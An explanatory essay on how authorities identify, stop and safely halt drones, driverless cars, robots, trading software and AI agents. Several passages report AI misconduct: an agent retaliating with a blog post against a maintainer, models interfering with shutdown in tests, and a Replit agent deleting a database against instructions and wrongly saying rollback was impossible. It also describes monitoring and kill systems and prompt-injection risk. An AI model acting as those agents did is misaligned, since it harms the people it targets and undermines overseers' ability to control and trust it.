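A police officer who sees a drone hovering over an accident has no driver to approach and no voice link to the operator. The drone's Remote ID broadcast, which the FAA calls a "digital license plate", is sent over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth and is supposed to help.

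The broadcast contains a serial number or a temporary session number, the drone's position and speed, the location of its control station, the time, and whether the drone is in an emergency. Ordinary mobile phones should be able to pick it up, according to *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023). The drone's reported position must be accurate to within 100 feet 95 per cent of the time, and a drone that cannot send the required messages may not take off, as *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (2022) explains. (An older drone with an add-on transmitter broadcasts its take-off point instead of the pilot's current location.)

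The pilot's location is probably the most useful part of the broadcast for the police, because an officer can walk over and tell the pilot to land. The broadcast doesn't include a name or telephone number. Anyone nearby can read the serial number, but linking it to an owner requires the FAA's registration records, just as anyone can read a car's number plate without learning who owns the car.

For several years most police couldn't make that link quickly either. The FAA began enforcing Remote ID in March 2024, and that June DroneLife (2024) described access to the registration database as "extremely limited". In *Drones* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the state, local and tribal police it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. Locating the operator was one of their biggest difficulties with unauthorized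 drones. Some local forces may not have had the technology to read the signal, according to GAO's *Drones take flight so do concerns about safety*.

By January 2026 the FAA had built DiSCVR, a tool that lets authorized users look up a drone's registration. The Department of Homeland Security has an agreement to use it, but the Justice Department opted out and has no direct access. In March 2026 the FAA showed state and local police an application for viewing registration data on drones flying nearby. Drones had carried Remote ID for about two years before police had a reasonably good way to look them up. Homeland Security had expected to finish its own Remote ID application by the end of August 2025, but GAO still lists that recommendation as open.

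The broadcasts were also unreliable at first. SkySafe, which sells drone-tracking services, examined seven brands shortly before enforcement began. ASDNews (2024) reported that only Skydio earned the top grade and that SwellPro, EXO and Yuneec were not compliant. SkySafe has a commercial interest in the subject and the results are old, so they are weak evidence about drones on sale now. Researchers later flew several commercial transmitters in field tests, and *Field Evaluation of Remote Identification Broadcast Performance* reports discrepancies between the results and the manufacturers' specifications.

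ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a larger study for the FAA, used Remote ID receivers near airports and other aviation sites to record more than 5,000 flights in a year. The data showed drones flying above the 400-foot limit and close to airports, and included the path of one that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis. But the receivers' limited range restricted the data, and many flights were too short for anyone to intervene. Remote ID therefore looks more useful for investigating a flight afterwards than for stopping one in progress.

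Factory robots don't need special arrangements for identifying the machine and reaching its operator, because the robot stays in one place, the employer that operates it owns the building, and a supervisor is usually within shouting distance.

### Giving an AI agent a number plate

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that anyone dealing with that instance could look up information about it. Chan and colleagues compare this to aircraft registration, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about 747s in general. The identifiers are meant partly to help when a system malfunctions and nobody knows whom to contact to shut it down.

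Identifying the instance matters because a developer may have millions of copies of a model running at once. Knowing only that an agent is Claude would help a hospital's network engineer about as little as knowing only that a car is a Toyota would help a traffic officer. An instance identifier would let the developer or deployer find the copy causing trouble and leave the others alone.

The closest thing to this in use is Web Bot Auth, a method for signing the requests that automated programs send to websites. The operator, usually the deployer, creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes one at a web address it controls. The agent signs each request with the other key, which is private. The website fetches the published key and checks the signature, which proves that the request came from whoever holds the private key. Another program can easily copy an agent's name, but it can't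 produce a valid signature without the private key.

Companies adopted the method before it was finished. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was signing its requests by July 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardizes the internet's protocols, set up a working group on Web Bot Auth that year. The general format for signing web requests became a published standard in 2024, but the documents that adapt it to bots were still drafts in early 2026.

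The signature scheme is mainly meant to help websites decide which bots to let in. A valid signature identifies the company behind an agent, but not necessarily the instance or the user, and it doesn't include a phone number. A companion proposal would let operators publish a card with their name and contact details. This would be easy to add and would probably be the most useful addition for emergencies. It would still only help with web traffic, so a dispatcher getting repeated calls from an agent would need something similar in the telephone network.

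Most agents don't identify themselves even in simpler ways. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing to users or outsiders that they were AI. At least six were set up to look like a person using an ordinary browser. Only ChatGPT agent was documented as signing its requests. The index relies largely on companies' published information, so some agents may behave better than their documentation suggests. But an outsider in a hurry would have only that documentation to rely on.

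### An agent with nobody to call

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in contributions and had reserved the task for newcomers. The agent then researched Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and hypocrisy.

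Shambaugh, who described the episode on his blog, had no way to find out who was responsible. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers, so no company was operating it as a service. None of the agent's own accounts led to a named person. Shambaugh could reply to the agent in public, and it later apologized, but he could not reach anyone who could switch it off.

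About a week later the operator, the user who had set up the agent, came forward anonymously, called the project a social experiment and denied having ordered the attack. The agent had kept running for six days after publishing the attack. The user had also switched it between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything it was doing. Even a perfect emergency line at one of those companies might therefore have reached someone who knew only part of what the agent was doing.

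A rude blog post isn't an emergency, and one case doesn't show how common untraceable agents are. But responders would also have had no contact for the operator if the agent had been flooding a hospital's servers. The website hosting an agent's account could suspend that account, which might be the best available option, although an agent with accounts elsewhere could continue.

### The privacy objection

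Compulsory identifiers would make it easier to find the people behind agents, but some of those people have good reasons not to be found. A personal agent might look up its user's illness, contact a divorce lawyer and donate to an unpopular cause. If it used the same permanent identifier each time, websites could combine their records and learn a lot about the user.

Tyler Brennan, who ran a drone-racing shop, argued in court that Remote ID amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld the rule, reasoning that people who fly drones in the open generally can't expect their location to stay private. This reasoning applies poorly to AI agents, because a drone pilot is outdoors, where anyone can look, while an agent's user may be at home asking about a medical test.

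Restricting who can look up the owner helps, but the register itself becomes a target. In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator obtained her address from California DMV records. Congress later restricted access to such records. A register of everyone's AI agents would be at least as tempting a target, and someone could impersonate an official to try to gain access.

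The objection is much weaker against a duty to be reachable than against a duty to be named. If an agent is attacking a hospital's servers, the hospital's engineer needs to reach someone who can stop it, but doesn't need to know whose agent it is. A deployer could give each agent a number that changes with every session, keep the link to the user private, and answer the emergency line itself. It could pause the agent within minutes and disclose the user's name later if a court ordered it to. Remote ID's session numbers already work roughly this way.

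This arrangement needs a deployer between the agent and its user, and MJ Rathbun didn't have one. For self-hosted agents, somebody would have to register the user directly, or model providers and websites would have to refuse agents without identifiers. Either would burden many harmless hobbyists, and a determined attacker would probably use a stolen identifier anyway. It seems reasonable to start with companies that deploy agents in large numbers, because they can afford to staff a telephone line and their agents are the most likely to fail by the thousand.

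## Orders to stop, move or keep out

An official who gets through to an operator usually wants the machine to stop where it is, move somewhere else, or keep out of an area. Stopping is the easiest of these to arrange, but it's no help with a car that has already stopped in front of a hydrant. Who may give each order depends on the machine:

| Order | Driverless car (California) | Drone (United States) | Industrial robot |
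|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Any emergency official, through the company; police and firefighters by hand, if the car has an override | Officials generally have to find the pilot | Anyone within reach of the button |
| Move | Same as for stopping | Same as for stopping | Trained staff, by hand |
| Keep out | Any emergency official, by message to the company | The FAA, often at a fire agency's request | Fences keep people and robots apart |

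### How an emergency geofencing message reaches the cars

If a gas main breaks under a street where robotaxis operate, a dispatcher in California can order the company to keep its cars away, but only if the dispatcher's agency has already arranged to send emergency geofencing messages. Under the statute on FindLaw, the agency first notifies the company that it wants to send these messages, and the company then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to explain how. An agency that hasn't done this before an emergency may only be able to telephone the company.

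The dispatcher may send the order by any commonly available means and describe the place by street address, intersection or coordinates. The statute doesn't specify how far from an address the cars must stay. The dispatcher also sets how long the order lasts. Within two minutes of receiving the order, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

The company has two minutes to issue the direction, but the cars have no deadline for following it. A car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers more than 0.8 miles in two minutes, so it could start well outside the area and reach the broken main before the company had violated any rule. Some news coverage makes the required response sound faster than it is. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, for example, describes a duty to make the vehicle detour or leave within two minutes.

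A keep-out order also does little to clear cars that can't drive. During San Francisco's blackout, one message could have kept more Waymos from entering the affected districts, but it probably wouldn't have moved those already waiting at intersections where the traffic lights were out.

The California DMV first proposed that an order stay in force until the agency that sent it lifted it. SFMTA objected that this would take up dispatchers' and crews' time, and noted that the statute lets an order lapse unless an official extends it. The DMV changed its text to match the statute. An order can now expire while a fire is still burning if nobody remembers to extend it. That is probably a better risk than leaving orders in force too long, since a busy fire crew could easily forget to reopen a street to robotaxis and nobody would have much reason to remind them.

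A company that ignores a keep-out order may face permit restrictions or suspension, according to a DMV statement in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Enforcement depends on someone noticing the violation. SFMTA asked the DMV to set up a working group of local officials to regularly discuss issues including how well companies respond to these orders.

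### Taking the wheel

Any emergency official can use the telephone line. If a company's cars have an override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency. The statute doesn't mention paramedics here, although they may well be the ones next to the car.

Cars without an override depend entirely on the company's remote staff. The statute requires that those staff be able to immobilize the car, hand it over, "or" move it as directed. Read literally, a company whose staff could only immobilize cars would comply. The statute also doesn't expressly require staff to obey orders, only to be able to carry them out. A court might well read in a duty to obey, but remote staff shouldn't be left unsure during an emergency whether they have one.

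Even with a steering wheel in the car, the official may need the company's help first. On 13 September 2023, crowds and traffic near an amphitheatre in Austin confused five Cruise cars, which got stuck in a closed intersection. In Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023), fire officials reported that a call to Cruise's first responder number had allowed them to take manual control and steer the cars out: "Not fast, but it worked." In Dallas, too, a Waymo employee had to unlock the car before deputy constable Banda could drive it. Releasing control remotely gives the company a chance to check who is asking, but it also means that the override can be no quicker than the phone call. (The local technicians that SB 1246 requires may eventually help.)

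The statute exempts commercial trucks of at least 10,001 pounds from the duties on override access, training and the voice link, and from the certificate of compliance that a company needs to renew or expand its permit. The geofencing duty still applies, so a truck company must keep its fleet away from a fire. But under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, only the makers of lighter vehicles have to certify that they will relay geofencing messages.

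The truck rules are stricter about detours. When a truck's approved route requires a detour, its remote staff "shall follow" the directions of first responders and traffic controllers. The California DMV also planned for directions that a truck can't lawfully obey, such as a detour under a low bridge. The company must then make sure the truck can park legally while somebody checks whether it fits. The statute for cars has no such procedure. AI agents would need a similar procedure, because an official who orders an agent off a hospital's network may not know what else depends on the agent.

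### Closed airspace and the drone over Los Angeles

A temporary flight restriction closes a block of airspace for a limited time. When aircraft are dropping water on a wildfire, the agency in charge asks the FAA for a restriction and the FAA publishes it. Pilots must then stay out unless they are doing relief work under the direction of the official in charge. This process is much slower than sending a dispatcher's message to a robotaxi company, but the restriction applies to every pilot at once, including pilots nobody has identified.

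The order reaches the pilot if the pilot checks for it, but may not reach the drone. For about a decade, the Chinese manufacturer DJI voluntarily filled part of this gap by blocking its drones from flying into certain restricted zones, such as those around major airports, unless the pilot obtained an unlock. DJI ended this blocking in the United States on 13 January 2025. Its app now shows warnings based on FAA data, which the pilot can dismiss and then fly on.

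DJI argued that the pilot should bear final responsibility, as American rules already require, and that Remote ID now helps the authorities catch offenders. The FAA had never required the limits, which sometimes made police and fire departments wait for an unlock before flying their own DJI drones in an emergency. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former policy head, called the change a remarkable shift in safety strategy and worried about pilots who know little about restricted airspace. His worry seems right for careless pilots, who are probably much more common than malicious ones, because a dismissible warning won't stop someone who is curious about a fire.

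Four days earlier, on 9 January, a man had launched a DJI drone from a parking garage in Santa Monica to look at the damage from the Palisades fire. He flew it about a mile and a half and lost sight of it, and it hit a firefighting plane that the government of Quebec had lent to Los Angeles. The drone punched a hole roughly three by six inches in the wing. The plane landed safely but was grounded for days while the fires still burned, and the repairs cost at least $65,000.

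The FAA had already closed the airspace. The pilot later pleaded guilty to unsafely operating a drone, and his lawyers said that he had relied on DJI's geofencing and that it had failed. DJI's change came after the crash, so it can't have been the cause. If the lawyers are right, the old limits weren't reliable. The published order failed to stop this drone because the pilot didn't heed it and the software didn't enforce it. California's rule for cars is better designed in this respect, since it makes one company responsible for getting the order to every machine.

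### The button that anyone can press

On a factory floor, the order to stop goes directly to the machine. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action can trigger one. The control is red, usually on a yellow background, and must work at all times and in every operating mode. The emergency stop overrides the machine's other functions, but it must not disable features meant to free a trapped person.

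A cleaner may press the emergency stop button as freely as the plant manager. Neither has to weigh the consequences of a stop first, because someone who sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague has no time to do so. The designers weigh them beforehand, when they decide whether the button should cut the power immediately or bring the machine to a controlled halt first.

They also have to decide how much each button stops. Since its 2015 edition, ISO 13850 has called the section of machinery that a button covers its "span of control". On a line of ten robots, one button might stop a single robot or all ten, and workers need to be able to tell which. An emergency stop for AI agents would raise the same question. Pausing one agent that is flooding a hospital's servers would cause little disruption, but pausing every agent built on the same model could interrupt thousands of unrelated businesses.

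### Cancelling every trade at once

Stock markets already have rules for stopping software. European rules known as RTS 6, which have applied since January 2018, require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unfilled orders to buy or sell, on any or all of the exchanges they use. The rules' term for this is "kill functionality". The operator is the trading firm, which roughly corresponds to an AI agent's deployer.

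A firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is behind each order, so it can cancel one program's orders without cancelling the rest. Its compliance staff must at all times be able to reach the people who control the kill function. A companion regulation, RTS 7, requires exchanges to have their own kill function. They must be able to use it when a firm asks for help because it can't cancel its own orders, and after a regulator or the exchange has suspended the firm. The exchange can therefore stop the software even if the firm can't or won't.

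The American firm Knight Capital showed in 2012 why the ability to stop isn't enough. Knight was installing new trading software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. When the market opened on 1 August, that server started running an old, unused function that kept sending out orders because it didn't register that they had already been filled. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, Knight was trying to fill 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes it made more than four million trades, involving 397 million shares, and lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

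Knight's engineers spent those minutes looking for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made those servers malfunction too. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the problem before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and its staff generally didn't read them.

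The SEC found that Knight had no procedures telling staff when to disconnect the system from the market. Staff could have disconnected it, but nobody had decided beforehand that they should respond to a flood of unexplained trades by disconnecting first and finding the cause later. Engineers naturally want to understand a fault before shutting down something valuable. Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so a crude rule to disconnect first would have been much cheaper than waiting, even if it had caused several unnecessary shutdowns a year.

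### What AI companies say they can halt

OpenAI has built a similar central system for its own research, described in *Control Room*. The system tracks the jobs in which researchers run models, including as agents, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI is both developer and deployer here, so it is clear who has to act.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (November 2026), explains how Control Room works. Other models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on how serious a problem looks, they either raise an alarm or pause the job themselves. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests a model run, the computers check whether it still has permission and refuse if it doesn't. The 35-second delay comes from a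 temporary store of earlier permissions, which takes time to update, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the computers refuse every request until it is working again.

This design doesn't ask the model to stop, because in some tests models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Cutting off the agent's access to the model is much more reliable, though it can't recall an email the agent has already sent or stop a separate program it has already started.

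The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. OpenAI's staff must pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* (August 2026). If the monitors don't stop the job themselves, the decision could therefore take fifty times as long as the halt. Even so, the rule makes pausing the default when nobody can explain an alarm, and Knight had no such default.

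Control Room covers research, and the 35-second figure doesn't apply to OpenAI's public products. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says those products run on a more centralized system and already have their own means of being taken offline. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it also told users they could interrupt the agent or stop its task at any time.

A developer can cut off hostile users' agents, but this can take days. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over ten days, while it was still investigating the extent of the operation. That may be quick for an investigation of that size, but it is a long time for an organization under attack.

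None of these companies' halts lets a hospital's network engineer stop an agent. The engineer can report the problem, but the right person may not read the report. The closest thing the web has to a keep-out order is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated programs should not visit. Obeying it is voluntary, and the internet standard that defines it states that it is not a form of access control. A website can also block an agent it can recognize, but this protects only that website.

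Orders to move also have a counterpart for AI agents. An agent might have locked a shared database, changed a password or taken over an account that the engineer urgently needs back. Stopping the agent would leave the engineer locked out, just as immobilizing a car leaves it in front of the hydrant. The engineer would also need the agent or its operator to restore access. Giving a stranger the power to order this is more dangerous than letting them stop the agent, because a thief would send the same instruction to hand over an account.

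### Proving who gave the order

A person can press a factory robot's stop button without proving their identity because they are standing in the factory. Even in Dallas, where Banda stood in uniform beside a car with cameras, the remote assistant asked who he was. When someone sends an order over a network, the operator can't see a uniform or where the sender is, and often has to decide within minutes whether to believe them.

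Technology companies have years of experience with this problem. American law lets them give the authorities a customer's data without a court order if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Police make emergency data requests under this law to find, for example, kidnapped children and people threatening suicide, so companies have good reason to answer quickly.

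Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that, in mid-2021, Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses to hackers posing as police officers. It also reported that Apple provided data in response to 93 per cent of all 1,162 emergency requests it received in the second half of 2020, and that Meta provided at least some data for 77 per cent of the 21,700 it received in the first half of 2021. These high rates made impersonating the police attractive, though they aren't evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests were presumably real.

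The problem persisted after the publicity. In November 2024 the FBI warned American companies that criminals were increasingly interested in fraudulent emergency requests. That month the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that Verizon had received more than 36,000 emergency requests in the second half of 2023 and had provided records for about 90 per cent of them. Krebs also gave figures from Kodex, which checks requests for technology firms. Of the 1,597 emergency requests Kodex had handled in a year, 485 (about 30 per cent) failed a second round of verification.

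The 30 per cent measures failed checks rather than fraud, and a real detective can fail a check by filling in a form badly. Kodex also makes its money from verification, so it has a commercial interest in the figure. But even if only a tenth of the failures were fraudulent, that would be about one request in 33, at a time when the industry already knew about the trick.

California's geofencing rule is vulnerable to the same kind of deception. The statute allows messages to be sent by any common means and doesn't require any check on the sender. The California DMV requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands", but that requirement mainly concerns hackers attacking the car. If a false message fooled the company's own staff, the command they sent to the fleet would be valid.

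AI agents add a further difficulty because outsiders can often address them directly. Developers already struggle to stop agents from following instructions that strangers have planted in web pages and emails. Training agents to obey anyone who claims to be a police officer would make this much worse. Emergency orders should therefore go to the operator through a channel the agent doesn't read, and the operator should then halt the agent from outside, as Control Room does.

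### When to obey without proof

An operator can be more trusting of orders to stop than of requests for data, because a company can usually restart an agent that it paused by mistake but can't take back an address that it gave to a stalker. A simple calculation shows how much more trusting it can be.

Let *p* be the probability that an order is genuine, *F* the cost of obeying a false order, and *R* the cost of refusing a true one. Obeying is the better choice when the expected cost of refusing is higher:

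p × R > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + R)

Suppose a message orders robotaxis off two blocks for half an hour. If the message is false and the company obeys, it loses perhaps $1,000 in fares. If the message is true and the company refuses, the delay to the fire engines might cost $99,000 on average in injuries and damage. These figures are invented, like the ones that follow. The company should obey if it sees more than a 1 per cent chance (1,000 / 100,000) that the message is true, even if it thinks a hoax is far more likely.

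Suppose someone claiming to work for a hospital under attack asks a large deployer to halt all its agents nationwide. Refusing a true order might cost $5 million, but obeying a false one might cost $50 million, so the deployer would need to be about 91 per cent sure the order was true. If the same person asks it to halt only the agents that are connecting to the hospital's servers, obeying a false order might cost $10,000, and the threshold drops to 0.2 per cent. Narrow orders therefore need hardly any proof, which adds to the case for identifying each running copy of an agent.

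A weakness of this calculation is that *p* doesn't stay fixed. If people learn that companies obey almost any order, more of them will send false ones, and the share of genuine orders will fall. A business could try to freeze a competitor's agents on the busiest shopping day of the year, and an extortionist could threaten to do it every day. So operators need some way to reject orders from impostors, even when obeying would cause little disruption.

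The obvious approach is for companies to register senders in advance. California's 30-business-day set-up already gives them a chance to do this, if they use it to find out who at the agency may send messages. But large fires bring in crews from other counties, and an unregistered captain may arrive first. A registered dispatch centre could pass on the captain's order, though this would take one more call. For AI agents, national incident response teams could pass on orders from hospitals and small businesses that would never register with every AI company.

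The operator can also call the agency back on a number it already has. This would probably catch many impostors, but a two-minute deadline leaves little time for it. If obeying the order would do little harm, the operator can comply first and call afterwards. If the agency has never heard of the order, the cars go back to work ten minutes later. The operator should call before obeying an order to move something or to hand over control of an account.

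The best protection against impostors may be to limit what an order can do. A geofencing message can only tell cars to leave or avoid an area, and it expires. An impostor could empty a street of robotaxis for a while, and perhaps strand a passenger, but couldn't send the cars anywhere in particular. The same limit would suit AI agents. Outsiders could order an agent to pause or stay off a particular system for a set time, but never to disclose data, pay anyone or take on a new task.

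Some agents, however, are dangerous to pause. An intruder would benefit if the agent watching a company's network stopped, and an agent that monitors hospital patients can't stop just because someone emails it an order. For agents like these, *F* is large even when the order is narrow. Their operators would have to confirm the order and have a person ready to take over the work before the agent obeys.

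## What the machine does after it stops

A driverless car that stops as soon as someone orders it to may block a fire station's exit. Regulators and engineers therefore also have to decide what condition a machine should be in after it stops, which engineers call its safe state. A parked car is usually harmless, but a walking robot that loses power can fall on the person next to it.

### The minimal risk condition

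The safe state of an automated vehicle is called its minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that a person or the driving system may bring the car to, to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. For example, a sensor may have failed, or the car may have entered fog it isn't designed for.

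A company that wants to test driverless cars must describe how the cars reach this condition. It must also describe how a car would come to a controlled stop if its driving system had failed too badly to reach that condition. A second, simpler computer that can only brake might do this.

For commercial service, the California DMV also requires a company to explain how a failing car would move a safe distance from active traffic lanes, "to the extent practicable", and what each staff member does once a car has stopped. The rules require only these descriptions, and don't set a time limit for leaving the lane or specify how often a car must succeed.

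The definition of a minimal risk condition also mentions only the risk of a crash. A car standing still on a narrow street with its hazard lights on may be unlikely to crash, so it can meet the definition while blocking an ambulance. In August 2023, San Francisco firefighters reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a badly injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise disputed this and said the ambulance had room to pass.

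Pulling over isn't always safer than staying in place. In the October 2023 crash that led to Cruise losing its permits, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly. A rule that cars must always clear the lane would have required the manoeuvre that injured her further, but if cars always stayed where they stopped, more of them would block ambulances.

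### Three ways to stop a robot

Factory engineers have a more precise vocabulary for stopping. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, from a Danish maker of robot arms, gives a use for each:

| Stop category | What happens | When the arm uses it |
|---|---|---|
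| 0 | Power goes off at once | The arm exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault |
| 1 | The arm stops under control, then power goes off | Someone presses the emergency stop |
| 2 | The arm stops under control and power stays on | Someone breaks the beam of a light curtain |

In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may swing away from its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. But a category 1 stop relies on the controller, which may be the part that has failed. If an arm is already moving faster than its limit, it makes sense to cut the power rather than rely on the controller to slow it down.

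Category 2 suits short interruptions. For example, when a worker reaches in to straighten a part, the arm holds its position while a safety system checks that it stays there, and then work continues. The standard ISO 13850 doesn't allow category 2 for emergency stops, because an arm that still has power could start moving again.

### Robots that fall over

Unlike a robot arm bolted to the floor, a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright because it has to keep adjusting its balance. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Oitzman, Prather and Little put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. They warn that one that fails badly is likely to tumble or slump and trap anyone or anything underneath, including toddlers and pets. A category 0 stop, which cuts the power, removes the robot's ability to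 catch itself and so may cause more harm than the danger that prompted it, as Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out.

*Built for the Real World*, by the American company Agility Robotics, describes an earlier version of its two-legged warehouse robot, Digit, that fell over when it lost communication with a safety controller outside the robot. The company then put a safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop. When someone presses the emergency stop, Digit's motors now stay powered until it can come to rest gently, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

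Agility Robotics' Digit robot needs its battery and leg motors to make a controlled stop, so a controlled stop doesn't protect anyone if the battery or a leg motor fails. The company keeps its deployed robots behind physical barriers, though it intends its next version to work without them.

The international standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, is unfinished. According to ISO, it was a committee draft as of June 2026, an early stage at which the committee's experts comment on the text. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so even the finished standard won't cover a humanoid that helps someone out of bed at home. A second part, on installing the robots for particular jobs, is to follow.

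### When a drone loses its link

A drone can't simply stop either, since it uses battery power just to stay in the air. It most often needs a safe state when it loses the radio link to its pilot. It may then fly back to where it took off, hover and wait for the link, or land where it is. It may also end the flight by cutting its motors, in some cases after releasing a parachute.

Each of these responses is dangerous in some situations. Many consumer drones return by climbing to a preset height and flying straight back. If that height is 30 metres and a 50-metre building is in the way, a drone that can't sense obstacles will hit it. Hovering works well during a brief interruption, but the battery will run low if the interruption lasts. Landing is fine over a field but not over a motorway. Cutting the motors drops the drone on whatever is below, though that may be the best choice if the drone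 is drifting towards an airport.

The pilot has to choose before take-off what the drone will do if the link fails, because no instruction will get through after that. The manufacturer can't make the choice alone, since it doesn't know about the building. European product rules require several classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable way to regain the link or, failing that, to end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to other people.

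Software can also fail to carry out the pilot's choice. In August 2010 a Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, lost its link over Maryland, and a software fault kept it from returning to base as programmed. It flew about 23 miles, into restricted airspace near Washington, before its operators regained control.

### An agent stops after 40 refunds

IEC 60204-1 doesn't cover AI agents. The following version of its categories for them is an original comparison and doesn't come from any standard:

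- **Category 0:** the deployer ends the agent's process at once and cancels its access to accounts and tools.
- **Category 1:** the agent finishes or undoes its current step, and the deployer then withdraws its access.
- **Category 2:** the agent finishes its current step and pauses, keeping its access and its record of the task.

Suppose a shop recalls a kettle and has an agent send $30 refunds to 100 customers, $3,000 in all. For each customer, the agent tells the bank to pay and then marks the refund as paid in the shop's records. The order to stop arrives just after the bank has made the 40th payment, before the agent has recorded it. The accounts then look like this:

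| Kind of stop | Paid by the bank | Paid in the shop's records | Still owed, according to the records | Agent's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | 40 refunds, $1,200 | 39 refunds, $1,170 | $1,830 | Withdrawn |
| Category 1, finishing the step | 40 refunds, $1,200 | 40 refunds, $1,200 | $1,800 | Withdrawn |
| Category 1, undoing the step | 39 refunds, $1,170 | 39 refunds, $1,170 | $1,830 | Withdrawn |
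| Category 2 | 40 refunds, $1,200 | 40 refunds, $1,200 | $1,800 | Kept |

After a category 0 stop, the shop's records don't match the bank's. The shop still owes 60 customers $1,800, but its records show 61 customers and $1,830. If another agent continues from those records, customer 40 gets a second refund and the recall costs $3,030. An extra $30 is trivial, but the same kind of error would be serious if the payments were for houses, or if a deployer had stopped thousands of agents at once.

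The accounts match after a category 1 stop, whether the agent undoes the current step or finishes it. Undoing the step works only if the bank can still cancel the 40th payment, so the agent may have to finish instead. The first 39 refunds stand either way, because the agent completed them before the order to stop arrived.

A category 2 stop leaves the accounts in the same state as finishing the step under category 1, and the agent can go straight on to customer 41 when someone releases it. While paused, though, it still has access to the shop's bank account. A robot arm in a category 2 stop has a safety system that checks it doesn't move, and a paused agent would need a similar external system to block any payment until its release.

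The best choice depends on why someone wants the agent to stop. If a thief has tricked it into sending refunds to the thief's account, finishing the step means paying the thief again, so the deployer should cut it off at once and correct the records later. If the shop only wants to check a customer's complaint, a pause is enough. Category 1 is probably the best default for cases in between, as long as the deployer defines a step narrowly. If the deployer treats the whole recall as one step, an agent told to "finish the current step" will pay the other 60 customers.

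The agent also needs a time limit, after which the deployer cuts it off even if it hasn't finished. Universal Robots builds its arms with such a limit on how long they can take to come to a standstill.

### Undoing steps and repeating them safely

An agent can stop cleanly only if its deployer knows which steps the agent can undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, sorts the effects of an agent's actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. An agent that has moved a file can move it back. It may not be able to recall a $30 refund that has reached the customer, but it may be able to compensate by charging the customer that amount. If it has emailed someone's medical results to the wrong person, it can't undo the disclosure. A sensible deployer would have the agent leave irreversible steps until last, or ask a person before taking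 them.

Several research systems undo an agent's actions automatically. SagaLLM (2025) prepares a compensating action for each step of a job and runs these actions in reverse order if the job fails, according to *POLAR* (2026). STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud computing systems, keeps a list of what it has done so that a separate "undo agent" can reverse it. *POLAR* objects that people can check these rollbacks only after they have happened. Its own system works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so a person can review them before approving the action. That would help in an emergency, when nobody has time to work out how to reverse a database change.

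Asking an agent what it can undo is not a reliable way to find out. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, despite instructions not to make changes. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

Another method is to save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that it can return to. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context (the text it is working from) and its environment, such as its files. Restoring the files alone can confuse the agent. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) notes that the agent's memory may then describe a state that no longer exists.

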